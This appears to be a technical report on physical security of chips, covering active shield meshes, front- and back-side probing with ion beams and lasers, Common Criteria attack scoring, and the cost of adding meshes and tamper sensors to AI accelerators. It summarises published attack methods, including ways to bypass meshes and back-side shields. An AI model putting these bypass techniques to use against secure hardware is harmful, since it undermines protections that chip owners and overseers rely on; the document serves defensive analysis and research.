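The older chips in the talk were much easier targets. On Motorola's SC27 and SC28 smartcard chips, an attacker could listen to the bus anywhere. Infineon advertised "layout scrambling" for an earlier SLE 66 chip, but Tarnovsky found its bus lines in numerical order. *What The Hell Is Inside There?* (Tarnovsky, 2009) describes chips of this older generation as easy to probe and glitch.

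Sometimes a protective layer shows the attacker where to look. Atmel's ATmega2560, an ordinary microcontroller with no shield mesh, has metal plates over the fuses that control its security settings. IOActive describes how an analyst searched for the plates and found the right connections in under 20 minutes, without removing any layers.

Later public work adds few named products with a mesh. In an undated abstract for the hardwear.io security conference, Walker, a consultant with 20 years of experience using ion beams for security analysis, promises to explain how attackers defeat shields but names no product. IOActive's ion beam attack on the RP2350 read the memory with the power off, so it did not have to keep a mesh working. The 2013 attacks on commercial chips went entirely through the back side. The SLE 66 is therefore the only named chip here for which public evidence, though indirect,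 points to a particular way of defeating an active mesh from the front.

### How makers responded

One early response was to shuffle the bus lines. On Motorola's SC49, the lines reach the processor in a different order from their order across the chip, so an eavesdropper records the bits of each instruction in the wrong order. Tarnovsky worked out the correct order from a photograph of the wiring. Eight lines can be arranged in only 40,320 ways, so a computer could also have tried them all.

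Infineon responded by trying to keep unencrypted data off the chip. Electronicstalk (2008) reported the launch of the SLE 78 family with a design called Integrity Guard, which encrypts data in the memories, caches, buses and processor. In the SLE 66, Tarnovsky could probe the decrypted instructions where they entered the core. According to Laackmann, the SLE 78's processor avoids working on plain data, so a needle in the same place picks up only encrypted values. The chip also has two processor cores that check each other, which should reveal many faults that an attacker introduces.

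Infineon announced this design in November 2008, more than a year before Tarnovsky's talk, which fits the company's statement that it already knew about such attacks. In 2010, Laackmann pointed to the new family as the remedy, but few devices contained it at the time.

Encryption inside the processor removes the easiest target, but the chip must still hold the encryption keys. An attacker may be able to find and tap the circuits that use them, or combine recordings from several wires, though this should take much more reverse engineering than finding a plain data bus. The mesh remains useful because encrypting the bus alone does not stop an attacker from cutting an alarm wire.

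The evidence for Integrity Guard comes mainly from its maker, Infineon. Silicon Trust's *1.5 billion chips sold* (2018) repeats Infineon's statement that eavesdroppers see only illegible data, and Silicon Saxony's *Infineon* gives a later total of 10 billion chips. These figures show that encryption throughout a chip is affordable in mass-produced smartcards, but not how long the chips would withstand an attacker like Tarnovsky.

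### How certifiers score an attack

Independent laboratories test smartcard chips for Common Criteria certification. In the European Union's version of the scheme, they rate attacks with a points system published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists version 2, dated December 2025, as the applicable version.

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, someone develops the attack, demonstrates it and writes instructions. In the exploitation phase, another attacker follows the instructions on a different copy of the chip. Each phase receives points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment. An attack receives extra points if it needs special test versions of the chip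 that outsiders would struggle to obtain. A higher total means a more difficult attack.

The equipment points depend mainly on purchase price. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are "standard", those up to €200,000 are "specialised", and more expensive ones are "bespoke". A high-end ion beam machine counts as bespoke and a low-end one as specialised. Either machine requires an expert operator, even if the attack is simple and well described.

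The example below scores an attack similar to Tarnovsky's. It assumes two months of analysis, only public information, 30 to 99 sample chips, a high-end ion beam machine, and seven hours for each repetition.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (more than a month) | 3 (less than a day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
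| Samples | 2 (30 to 99) | 0 (fewer than 10) |
| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

The sum is 30 points. A chip whose easiest successful attack scores 25 to 30 is rated as resistant to attackers with "moderate" potential. The top rating, resistance to attackers with "high" potential, requires at least 31, so this chip would miss it by one point.

Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way:

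- If each repetition takes two days instead of seven hours, the total rises to 31 and the chip earns the top rating.
- If a low-end ion beam machine is good enough, the total falls to 26.
- If the first attack reveals a master key shared by all the chips, the exploitation phase gets no points. The total is then 17, which corresponds to the lowest rating, "basic".

The last case gives a numerical answer to Borchert's argument about attacking only one computer. The same physical attack can result in a moderate or basic rating for a chip, depending on how the manufacturer distributes its keys.

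A top rating means that the evaluators found no successful attack worth fewer than 31 points. A chip could correctly hold this rating even if an expert could break one in two months and then open another every two days. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, links this level of resistance to AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of Common Criteria vulnerability analysis.

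The score is also partly an estimate. ENISA expects testing a new chip at this grade to take about three person-months, and evaluators often estimate the effort of the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out. They can do more in the same time than an outsider, because the manufacturer can supply design information and special samples. The manufacturer may challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the manufacturer and evaluators can't agree. This discussion can determine the rating, because a single point can move a score across the threshold.

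The guidance covers attacks on the alarm as well as on the mesh. It lists disconnecting a chip's security features as a use of ion beams, and requires evaluators to consider gaps in sensor coverage and sensors that an attacker has disconnected. Academic measures that count only exposed wires and rerouting distances leave out attacks on the alarm.

Ratings can become outdated as tools get cheaper. If the price of a capable ion beam machine drops below €200,000, it counts as specialised rather than bespoke equipment, and an attack that scored 32 would score 28. ENISA also lets evaluators reconsider the bespoke classification when the equipment can be rented. Renting is cheap, so the purchase price probably overstates this barrier, although the attacker still needs a skilled operator.

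The 2011 post says that Common Criteria certification "does not mean much to an attacker armed with current tools". Its example is a newly certified chip from ST's ST23 family whose mesh wires were almost 1 micrometre wide and 1 to 2 micrometres apart. If the target wire lies 5 micrometres below the mesh, with the same clearances as in the earlier bypass example, a 2-micrometre gap stops only beams with an aspect ratio below about 3.5, while a 1-micrometre gap stops those below about 11. The wider gap would be a serious weakness, but the chip could still deserve its certificate if other defences made the rest of the attack difficult enough.

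The points system was written for smartcards and similar devices. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, still rates attacks with it, but wants a method that accounts better for software attacks. The tables would also need adjusting for much more expensive chips, because using up 50 samples adds only two points in the example above, which makes sense when a chip costs pennies.

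### Attacks that nobody publishes

The public record is evidence that some attacks are possible, but not of how often they succeed. An engineer who spends six months on a chip and fails has little to present at a conference, so failures are rarely reported. One exception is the abstract of Tarnovsky's later Black Hat talk, *Semiconductor Security Awareness, Today and Yesterday* (2010), which mentions satellite television chips that nobody had yet hacked. Because so few failures are reported, secure chips look weaker than they are.

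Confidentiality keeps some successful attacks out of the public record. Infineon's researchers had broken the SLE 66 design before Tarnovsky did, but the public learned of it only because a journalist asked for a response. IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* described the attack as something nobody had done before, "or at least admitted to publicly", and said government agencies had probably already done it or soon would. Tarnovsky did not intend to publish the details of his attack, and he planned to test other vendors' TPMs.

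Certification laboratories probably have the best evidence, because they test many chips by a common method and see the attacks that fail. ENISA's document only outlines each attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and scored examples. There was a similar dispute over bank card terminals. *Thinking inside the box*, a presentation on their security, criticises the British payments association APACS for refusing to release evaluation reports. APACS replied that publication would make the terminals' protections less effective. The presentation also argues that laboratories chosen by the manufacturer have the wrong incentives, and that hostile testing would correct those incentives.

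Academic researchers face restrictions as well. *Real world AES key extraction* (2010), slides by Skorobogatov, describes a much faster way to extract keys from secure chips by analysing the signals they give off. An industrial sponsor kept the sensor's details under a strict confidentiality agreement, and only chip manufacturers and large companies could collaborate.

These restrictions also delay the information that does become public. When Tarnovsky gave his talk, Infineon was already calling the SLE 66 family obsolete, and the family's design went back to a chip from about 1998. Because published attacks mostly concern older chips, anyone buying the newest secure chip has to rely on a certificate and the manufacturer's word.

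## Attacks through the back of the chip and defences against them

Tarnovsky attacked the SLE 66 from the front, through its mesh. He ruined about 80 chips, spending roughly six hours on each, before he first succeeded. Dmitry Nedospasov, then a doctoral student at TU Berlin, gave these figures in December 2013 at a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. By then Nedospasov, Tarnovsky and four colleagues had found a way to avoid the mesh by attacking chips from the back.

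### Why a mesh does not protect the back

According to *Backside Polishing Detector*, by Manich, Arumí and colleagues, a chip's wiring is about 15 micrometres thick and the silicon beneath it is about 300. The transistors lie where the two meet. An attacker who starts from the back has much more material to remove, but it contains no wires to avoid. Most of this silicon only supports the chip and carries heat away, so the chip usually keeps working without it. Nedospasov said one chip still worked after the team had polished away 99% of the thickness of its back side.

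The lowest wires are the closest to the back of the chip, so moving secret wires to lower layers, as internal shielding does, hides them from the front but brings them nearer to an attacker at the back. The comparator that checks the mesh is exposed too, because its transistors lie in the same silicon. An extra mesh below the secret wires, as in iPROBE, can protect those wires from behind, but it can't cover the transistors, which lie beneath every metal layer.

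An attacker can also read a signal at the transistor itself, by making contact with one of its terminals. Covic, Shi and colleagues, in *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures*, calculated whether an ion beam could do this to two neighbouring transistors in the 14, 10 and 7-nanometre generations. They assumed that the attacker had already thinned the silicon to 100 nanometres at that spot. Both holes fit if:

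3L + b ≤ 7L − 10

All lengths are in nanometres. L is a unit that shrinks with each generation (8, 6 and 4). A terminal is 3L wide, and neighbouring terminals are 7L apart. The width of the beam's cut, b, is 100 divided by the aspect ratio. Each hole is 3L + b wide, and the limit is 7L − 10, where the 10 is a safety margin between the holes. With an aspect ratio of 10, each hole is 34 wide in the 14-nanometre generation, where the limit is 46. In the 7-nanometre generation, the hole is 22 wide and the limit is 18, so the attack fails. But this limit applies only to the smallest transistors. Larger ones leave room to stagger the holes, and an attacker who needs only one signal doesn't have to fit two holes side by side.

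### Reading a chip with infrared light

Attackers can also read signals through the silicon without touching the circuits. Silicon strongly absorbs light only if each photon has enough energy to free an electron, about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres, so silicon is largely transparent to near-infrared light with wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres.

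Chipmakers' own failure analysts developed the methods, because the growing number of metal layers blocked their access from the front. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that the equipment is now available in laboratories around the world. Renting it costs a few hundred dollars an hour, similar to the rate for an ion beam machine, according to Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?*

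The simplest method uses only a sensitive camera. Nedospasov estimates that a transistor emits a photon perhaps once in every 10,000 times it switches, so the chip has to repeat the same operation millions of times before an image forms. Nedospasov's group needed about a year to find a place on one chip where the camera showed the data bus.

In optical probing, the attacker shines a laser through the back of the chip, and the voltage in a transistor slightly changes the reflected light. Holding the laser on one transistor reveals its signal over time. Scanning a larger area and filtering the reflections for one frequency shows every transistor that switches at that frequency. An attacker who knows the clock frequency from the datasheet can use this to find the flip-flops and then read them. On some devices this requires no physical change to the chip, according to *Real-World Snapshots vs.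 Theory* (2020).

A laser can also read memory in a chip that is no longer running. Nedospasov's group lowered the supply voltage enough to stop the processor but not enough to erase the memory. They scanned the memory with a laser and measured tiny changes in the supply current, which differed between cells holding a 0 and a 1. The resulting image showed the stored bits, but the group did not develop this into a complete attack.

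Rahman and colleagues note that conventional light sensors fail to detect the lasers used for optical probing, because these lasers mainly heat the silicon. The wavelength of a probing laser is typically 1.3 micrometres, at which a photon carries about 0.95 electronvolts, too little to free an electron in a photodiode. Lasers used to cause faults have slightly shorter wavelengths, which free electrons but still penetrate the silicon.

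Optical reading also weakens the defence of splitting each secret bit into several random ones. The estimated limit of eight probes for an attacker applies to probes that touch wires, whereas a laser does not need a separate contact for each signal. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* questions the security model behind such splitting schemes.

### The 2013 attacks

In *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (2013), Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues used an ion beam to attack working chips through the back. They read data from a processor's bus and changed the security fuses of an ATmega microcontroller.

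For the first attack, they polished the back until 25 to 30 micrometres of silicon remained, then used the ion beam to open a path to a single wire, which Nedospasov recalled was in the third metal layer. They brought the signal to the surface with deposited metal and placed a probe needle on it. As in Tarnovsky's earlier attack, the wire carried data that the chip had just decrypted, so the team did not need to break the encryption. They accidentally joined two wires, but separated them with the beam and carried on with the same chip.

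The fuses in the second attack are memory cells that hold a chip's settings. The ion beam's image showed which of eight fuses were set, because stored charge changed how bright they appeared. The team then altered the fuses by cutting or adding connections, and read the new values back from the chip.

The researchers used an ion beam machine that was about ten years old, and after its positioning motors failed, they moved the chip by hand with fine screws. The chips were five to ten years old. Nedospasov expected a new machine to work on newer chips, but the team had not tested this. The results show that the work can be done with old equipment, but it also took specialists in semiconductors, optics and chip security.

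Nedospasov said in his talk that chips had no countermeasures against attacks from the back. The abstract (Chaos Computer Club, 2013) says more cautiously that chip vendors could do little to prevent them. Six researchers could hardly have examined every secure chip on the market, and the probe attempt detector, which also responds to contacts made from behind, had already been simulated. Still, the criticism of commercial products was probably fair, because most published defences for the back came later.

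### What has changed since

Researchers have since built several back-side shields, but protection has not become standard. In a 2021 TU Berlin thesis, Amini described optical access through the back as the most successful kind of attack in recent years and wrote that proper and affordable protection was still missing.

As transistors have shrunk, it has become harder to separate the signals of neighbouring ones with a laser, because its spot is about a micrometre wide, much larger than a modern transistor. Electron beams can be much finer, and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *nanoEBeam* project, which ran in Germany from 2020 to 2025, set out to use them to read nanoscale chips from the back.

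Researchers disagree about how transparent newer chips are. Covic and colleagues state that the heavily doped silicon in the latest generations blocks infrared light unless the attacker first opens a hole. In the same year, Vashistha and colleagues wrote that optical probing works on most flip-chip parts without polishing. Both may be right about different chips. Thinner silicon absorbs less light, so doping slows an attack but does not prevent it.

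Some of the newest chips have power wiring on the back. ASM International, a materials engineering society, warned in 2023 that Intel's version, PowerVia, and similar designs would reduce access for failure analysts, who had no known alternative to optical methods from the back. The wiring will also obstruct attackers who use these methods, but ordinary power wires do not raise an alarm when cut.

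### Why flip-chip parts are most exposed

A flip-chip part already has its silicon side on top. A metal lid often covers it, but removing the lid and cleaning the surface is enough preparation for many optical attacks. The connections to the package are underneath, so the chip can keep running on its normal circuit board while the attacker works on it. Nedospasov suggested that an attacker could even polish a phone's processor without taking it off the board.

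To reach the front, an attacker would have to detach the die, which would cut its power and signal connections. On a chip that produces a lot of heat, such as an AI accelerator, any defence on the back has to share the space with the cooler.

The back of a wire-bonded die is glued down, but this gives little protection in a bank card. Nedospasov's group exposed the silicon in a card-style package by removing the middle metal contact with a scalpel. A card designer has to protect both sides of the die, whereas the first priority for a flip-chip part is the back.

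An exposed back also allows attacks that need neither an ion beam nor a laser. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, describe how a needle on the bare silicon can pick up small voltage changes caused by the circuits. About 10,000 recordings were enough to reveal the key of an unprotected AES core. In another experiment, short high-voltage pulses applied through the needle caused errors in small areas of the chip. The researchers then recovered all 16 bytes of an AES key by comparing correct and faulty results.

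### Monitored metal on the back

One remedy is to give the back its own mesh. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) describes a test chip built with a copper wire winding across its back. Vertical metal connections through the die, called through-silicon vias, join the wire to a detector among the transistors on the front. A current of less than 150 nanoamperes flows through the wire to ground. If someone cuts the wire, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises, and a storage cell records an alarm.

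The chip used a 130-nanometre process and measured 4 by 3 millimetres. The team thinned the silicon to 40 micrometres and set the copper 10 micrometres deep into it, in lines 15 micrometres wide with 10-micrometre gaps. The detector takes up only 300 square micrometres, or 0.0025% of the chip's area, but thinning the wafer, etching it and adding the copper also increase the manufacturing cost. Miki and colleagues expect the increase to be modest if the chip has through-silicon vias anyway, though they give no price.

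Cutting the copper with a laser set off the alarm immediately. The shield also reduced the signal that a needle could pick up from the back. The part that revealed the key became about 440 times weaker, and its pattern disappeared from the recording. An infrared laser disturbed the circuits when aimed at a gap between the copper lines, but not when aimed at the copper itself. The lines cover only about 60% of the surface, so the designer has to place key registers and the detector underneath them.

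The gaps between the lines are a weakness against finer tools. Miki and colleagues argue that a standard needle can't fit through them because its tip is more than 30 micrometres wide, but Helfmeier and colleagues used a needle of about 1 micrometre. An ion beam could also mill a hole 8 micrometres wide through a gap. The hole would need an aspect ratio of only 5 to reach the transistors 40 micrometres down, and machines could already manage 12 in 1999. Miki and colleagues expect future versions with much finer lines to stop ion beams.

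An attacker could also reroute the wire. The detector only checks that current can reach ground, so an attacker could bypass most of the wire with a short connection from its near end to ground. Miki and colleagues suggest placing a second line between the bends and holding it at the supply voltage, so that a careless bridge would touch it and raise the alarm. But an ion beam operator could probably insulate this line and build a bridge across it.

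Miki and colleagues do not consider attacks with the power off a serious problem, because the detector will find a broken wire when the chip restarts. But as with a mesh on the front, the detector will miss the attack if the attacker repairs the wire first. Miki and colleagues also suggest that the detector test itself at each start, which would make it harder for an attacker to hold its output permanently at "no alarm".

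A later design puts the copper in a separate piece of silicon, which is bonded to the back of the chip. In the sample that Nagata and Miki describe, the chip is only 20 micrometres thick and the added piece is 375. The copper can therefore be deeper and its lines closer together, which also blocks laser light arriving at an angle. A new detector measures the capacitance of the copper, so it should respond when a tool comes close as well as when the wire breaks, but the researchers have shown this only in simulation. Removing the added piece would leave a very fragile chip, though Helfmeier and colleagues worked with silicon only slightly thicker.

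Covic and colleagues propose a shield with many separate wires, more like an active mesh on the front. The wires would carry test patterns, and the chip would also check the wires' electrical properties. The design places a via 10 micrometres wide every 25 micrometres across the chip. A 322-square-millimetre Intel processor would need about 518,000 vias, which would occupy 16% of its area. Nobody has built the shield, and the area estimate covers only the vias.

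The difference between 16% and 0.0025% comes mainly from the number of connections. A single winding wire needs only a via at each end, but it is easier to reroute than many independent wires. To get past the larger shield, an attacker would have to grind it away and rebuild wiring with the same electrical properties on the thinned chip. Covic and colleagues think this would require a cleanroom. They do not consider an attacker who edits the comparator instead, so an attack could be easier than they suggest.

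The French research institute CEA-Leti has designed a shield that should make the die crack if someone thins it. *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips*, by Borel and colleagues, describes a winding metal track combined with weak points in the silicon. This protection could work even with the power off. In *Chip security shield blocks backside hacks*, Clarke reports that the track lies between two polymer layers. One is opaque to infrared light and hides the track's route, and the other is meant to reveal chemical attacks. Vashistha and colleagues point out that the published description does not cover acid etching or whether the shield suits flip-chip parts.

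### Two dies back to back

Another option is to bond two dies with their silicon sides facing each other. Each die's mesh is then on the outside, so an attacker from either direction meets a mesh first. Cioranesco and colleagues, who designed the cipher-based shield for the front, also described this arrangement.

The main drawback is that the second die adds cost and thickness, which Miki and colleagues give as a reason to put the shield in the silicon itself. The outer die also needs its own electrical connections, and heat from the inner die has to pass through it. The outer die's mesh has the same weaknesses as any front-side mesh, but an attacker who defeats it still has to get through an extra layer of silicon to reach the inner die's transistors, which should add considerable work.

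### Scrambling and blocking light

Some defences are designed to disrupt the optical signal. Nanopyramids, tiny pyramid-shaped silicon structures that designers can place in selected parts of a chip, scatter the reflected laser light so that an attacker can't easily tell what a register holds. Vashistha and colleagues note that factories could make them without an additional mask, one of the costly templates that define a chip's layers. But nanopyramids do not raise an alarm or stop an ion beam.

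An opaque coating blocks the laser until the attacker removes it, so the chip also needs a way to detect its removal. A 2012 proposal by Zachariasse uses some of the chip's silicon junctions to send light towards the back surface and others to measure the reflection. Damaging the surface changes the reflection. On its own, this would not detect a laser attack that leaves the surface untouched, so Amini and colleagues added an opaque layer and a coating whose reflection depends on the angle of the light. The coating would be hard to imitate without knowing its exact properties. Vashistha and colleagues warn that polishing or etching can still defeat such protective layers.

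### Sensors for thinning and heat

A chip can also measure how much silicon it has left. Manich and colleagues designed a detector with two groups of through-silicon vias, one larger than the other. Each via has a capacitance that depends on the thickness of the silicon around it. As an attacker polishes the back, the difference between the two groups shrinks, and a counter gives a higher reading. Simulations in a 65-nanometre process gave these results, with the ranges allowing for manufacturing differences:

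| Silicon remaining | Reading |
|---|---|
| 250 micrometres (untouched) | 77 to 105 |
| 200 micrometres | 98 to 126 |
| 150 micrometres | 133 to 168 |
| 50 micrometres | 322 to 357 |
| 25 micrometres | 371 to 413 |

The ranges for 250 and 200 micrometres overlap, so the chip can't reliably detect light polishing. It can reliably detect thinning once less than 187 micrometres of silicon remain, well before the silicon reaches the 25 to 30 micrometres left in the 2013 attacks. Thinning is permanent, so the chip can also detect it if it happened while the power was off. When the researchers simulated an attacker attaching a probe to disguise the change, the reading still stayed far from normal.

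The detector would take up about 471 square micrometres, or five millionths of the area of an ordinary processor, but nobody has reported making one. Through-silicon vias are also expensive for cheap chips. The five vias measure only the silicon around them, so an attacker might escape detection by thinning a small area elsewhere. The detector also can't detect an attacker who reads the chip without thinning the silicon.

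Heat sensors are better suited to detecting laser attacks. A laser warms the silicon slightly and changes the speed of nearby ring oscillators, so a chip can compare several of them and raise an alarm if one drifts. Tajik and colleagues used this method in 2017 to detect laser attacks on an Altera programmable chip, according to Vashistha and colleagues. The sensors use ordinary circuits and need no changes to the back of the chip, which makes them the easiest of these defences to adopt. However, they take up area and use power, and designers have to place them close to the secrets.

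Tamper sensors also have to be running to detect an attack. When Nedospasov's group read memory with a laser, the supply voltage was too low for the processor to work, and an alarm circuit might have stopped as well. A chip would need to detect the falling voltage and erase its memory before it lost the power to do so.

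## What meshes and sensors would cost on an AI accelerator

Researchers have tried most of these defences only on small chips or in simulations of single circuits. The test chip with the copper shield on its back measured 12 square millimetres. The H100, an accelerator that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, has a die of about 814 square millimetres, and its successors draw more than 1,000 watts. Nobody seems to have published a shield mesh design for a chip like these. We therefore have to estimate the costs by scaling up figures from much smaller chips, which is more reliable for some costs than for others.

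### What accelerators already have

NVIDIA built the security features of its accelerators mainly to stop a cloud operator from reading or changing a customer's data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes these features for Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. At start-up, secure boot ensures that the chip runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed. The factory also fuses a secret signing key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a report on its hardware and firmware, a step called attestation. A customer's software can check the report before sending the chip any secrets.

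The chip encrypts the data it exchanges with the server's main processor. Blackwell added encryption for NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat.

These features protect the connections between chips much better than the circuits inside them. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" among the threats they address, such as plugging a device into a connection to record its traffic, but place "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. They don't define the latter term, but editing a chip with an ion beam surely qualifies.

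Their white paper mentions no mesh, light sensor or glitch detector, but the chips may still contain some, because the paper is only an overview and much of the system is secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together an account from scattered documents and experiments, and fill the remaining gaps with informed guesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper, also calls the system difficult to inspect. A glitch detector could easily go unnoticed among billions of transistors, but laboratories that take chips apart would probably recognise a mesh over the whole die. Buyers can't count on any of these protections, because the maker doesn't promise them.

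Accelerators contain sensors for other purposes. A 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), found that the H100 counts its calculations, instructions and memory accesses and measures its data traffic and power consumption. RAND suggested adapting these counters to enforce licence limits. However, they exist for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them as the weakest option against a hostile owner. Such a power meter would probably also miss a glitch that lasts a tiny fraction of a second.

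The closest thing to a shielded accelerator is Versal TR, a planned family of smaller chips that AMD announced in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. AMD bonds a second die, which contains sensors, across the entire back of the main die. The chip will not start if someone has removed or tampered with this protection die. Its improved glitch detectors can also catch glitches that hit two supply voltages at once.

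AMD intends these chips for equipment such as defence systems, industrial controls and network hardware. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate. Samples are due in the second half of 2027 and full production in the first half of 2028. AMD says the chips don't compromise performance or power, but its announcement includes no price, temperature measurements or independent tests.

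AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) responds to a researcher's report about its older 7-Series programmable chips. It advises customers at higher risk of physical attack to consider a secure enclosure or a coating that makes the back of the die hard to reach.

### Silicon area

The area a mesh needs depends mostly on whether it covers the whole die or only the circuits that hold keys and enforce rules. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, proposed putting those circuits into a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. Suppose this module takes up 1 square millimetre, or 0.12% of an H100-sized die. The basic version of internal shielding, which uses the chip's ordinary signals as mesh signals, added less than 3% to the area of a simulated encryption core. For the module, that would be less than 0.03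 square millimetres. A conventional mesh with its own cipher added about 400% to the same kind of core, which for the module would still be only about 4 square millimetres, or 0.5% of the die.

If the wires are 2 micrometres apart from centre to centre, a mesh over the whole die would need about 407 metres of wire per layer, compared with half a metre over the module. A square die of this size is 28.5 millimetres wide, so it would need about 14,000 parallel wires, each with its own driver and receiver. If each driver and receiver pair took up 20 square micrometres, all the pairs would occupy only 0.3 square millimetres.

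The mesh would also use very little electricity. At the capacitance that Weiner and colleagues assumed for a bus line, 407 metres of wire come to about 31 nanofarads. Charging all of it to 1 volt a thousand times a second takes about 30 microwatts, which is negligible next to the accelerator's 1,000 watts. The main drawback of a whole-die mesh is therefore that it takes up metal the designer could have used for something else.

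Shields on the back of the die can take up much more silicon. The vertical connections in Covic and colleagues' proposal would occupy 16% of the chip, which on an H100-sized die is about 130 square millimetres for 1.3 million connections. A single winding wire would need almost no silicon.

Designers of large accelerators have little room to make the die bigger. Standard lithography machines expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres, so an H100-sized die can grow by only about 5%. Beyond that, any area used for security reduces the area available for computing.

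Another proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of small security blocks across the die, each checking separately whether the chip has a current authorisation. Ansari calculates that 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would add less than 1% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100, though nobody has built the design. An attacker would have to make many edits, but the blocks are exposed, and shielding them all would mean covering most of the die with a mesh. A designer therefore probably has to choose between many scattered blocks and one well-shielded module.

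### Metal layers and power delivery

The top metal layers have the thickest wires and so the lowest resistance. On a large processor, designers use them mainly to spread the supply current across the die. A mesh in those layers leaves less metal for delivering power.

Losing top metal to a mesh hardly matters on a smartcard chip, which uses very little power. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amperes. If its top metal has an effective resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm, the voltage drops by 12.5 millivolts across it, and the metal gives off about 16 watts of heat. If a mesh takes half of this metal, the resistance doubles. The voltage then drops by another 12.5 millivolts, the chip wastes about another 16 watts, and the designer has to raise the supply voltage or accept a slower clock. The resistance figure is invented, but the current is realistic, and it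 is far larger than in any chip on which researchers have tested a mesh.

The manufacturer could instead add one or two metal layers for the mesh. Each extra layer adds processing steps to every wafer, and chipmakers don't publish what a layer costs. The mesh would also need openings for the connections between the solder bumps and the power wiring underneath. In a flip-chip package, the mesh would protect the side that faces the circuit board, where an attacker is less likely to start.

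A mesh over the security module alone avoids most of these problems. The module needs little current, and the mesh covers only a tiny share of the top metal, so the power wiring can go around it. Moving the power supply to the back of the die, as Intel's PowerVia does, frees metal on the front, but a shield on the back then has to share space with the power wiring.

### Cooling

A shield over the silicon side of the chip lies directly in the path of the heat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the heat output of NVIDIA's B200 as up to 1,200 watts and concludes that any protective layer between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well.

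The temperature difference across a layer is:

ΔT = q × t / k

Here q is the heat flowing through each unit of area, t is the thickness of the layer and k is the thermal conductivity of its material. A die of 814 square millimetres that gives off 1,000 watts has a heat flow of 1.23 watts per square millimetre. (This is a demanding case, because the B200 spreads its heat over two dies.) With typical conductivities, the formula gives these results:

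| Added layer | Temperature difference |
|---|---|
| Copper, 10 micrometres | 0.03 °C |
| Silicon dioxide, 2 micrometres | 2 °C |
| Silicon, 375 micrometres | 4 °C |
| Polymer, 10 micrometres | 61 °C |
| Polymer, 50 micrometres | 307 °C |

Copper wires barely impede heat, but a polymer film thin enough for most other purposes would block enough of it to make the chip unusable. This is a problem for CEA-Leti's shield, whose metal track lies between two polymer layers. The silicon layer in the table is as thick as the piece added in the shield that Nagata and Miki describe. It is much less of a problem, especially because their design also thins the chip to 20 micrometres, leaving less silicon for the heat to cross. But the bond between the chip and the added piece matters a great deal, because even a thin layer of glue conducts heat poorly.

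Suppose the cooling liquid is 40 °C below the chip's temperature limit, and the chip reaches this limit at 1,000 watts. An added layer that causes a 4 °C difference at that power lowers the chip's maximum power to about 910 watts. The operator could instead make the liquid 4 °C colder, which takes more energy in the cooling plant. With the thinner polymer film, the power limit would be about 400 watts. Hot spots worsen the problem, since parts of a die give off much more heat than the average.

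The security module can't easily have its own small cover on the back because the cooler needs a flat surface. The manufacturer would instead have to set the shield into the silicon, as Miki and colleagues did with their copper wire. This would add almost no resistance to heat flow, but the team had thinned the silicon to 40 micrometres, and a thinner die spreads heat less well away from its hot spots.

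Petrie and Aarne instead suggest putting the cooler inside the protected area with the chip. The protective layer then no longer has to carry all the heat through a thin film, but air or liquid has to pass through the boundary.

### False alarms

An accelerator's normal workload disturbs its tamper sensors. When thousands of cores start working at once, the current jumps and the voltage dips. For example, an extra 600 amperes flowing through a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 30 millivolts. A glitch detector has to tolerate such dips and still detect an attack. Heat sensors meant to detect the slight warming from a laser face a similar problem, because the workload constantly creates and moves hot spots.

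Covering a large die also takes many sensors, and their false alarms add up. If a chip can tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 years of operation and has about 800 detectors, one per square millimetre, each detector can average no more than one false alarm in about 8 million years.

A cluster of 100,000 chips with this rate would still see ten false alarms a year. How much they cost depends on how the operator uses the cluster. In training, all the chips may work on one model, and a failure of any chip stops the job until the operator restarts it from the last saved state. In other uses, each chip may work separately. The table assumes that every alarm costs half an hour of work, that a chip-hour is worth $2, and that a chip costs $40,000:

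| Use of the cluster | Yearly cost if an alarm resets the chip | Yearly cost if an alarm destroys the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One job on all 100,000 chips | $1 million | $1.4 million |
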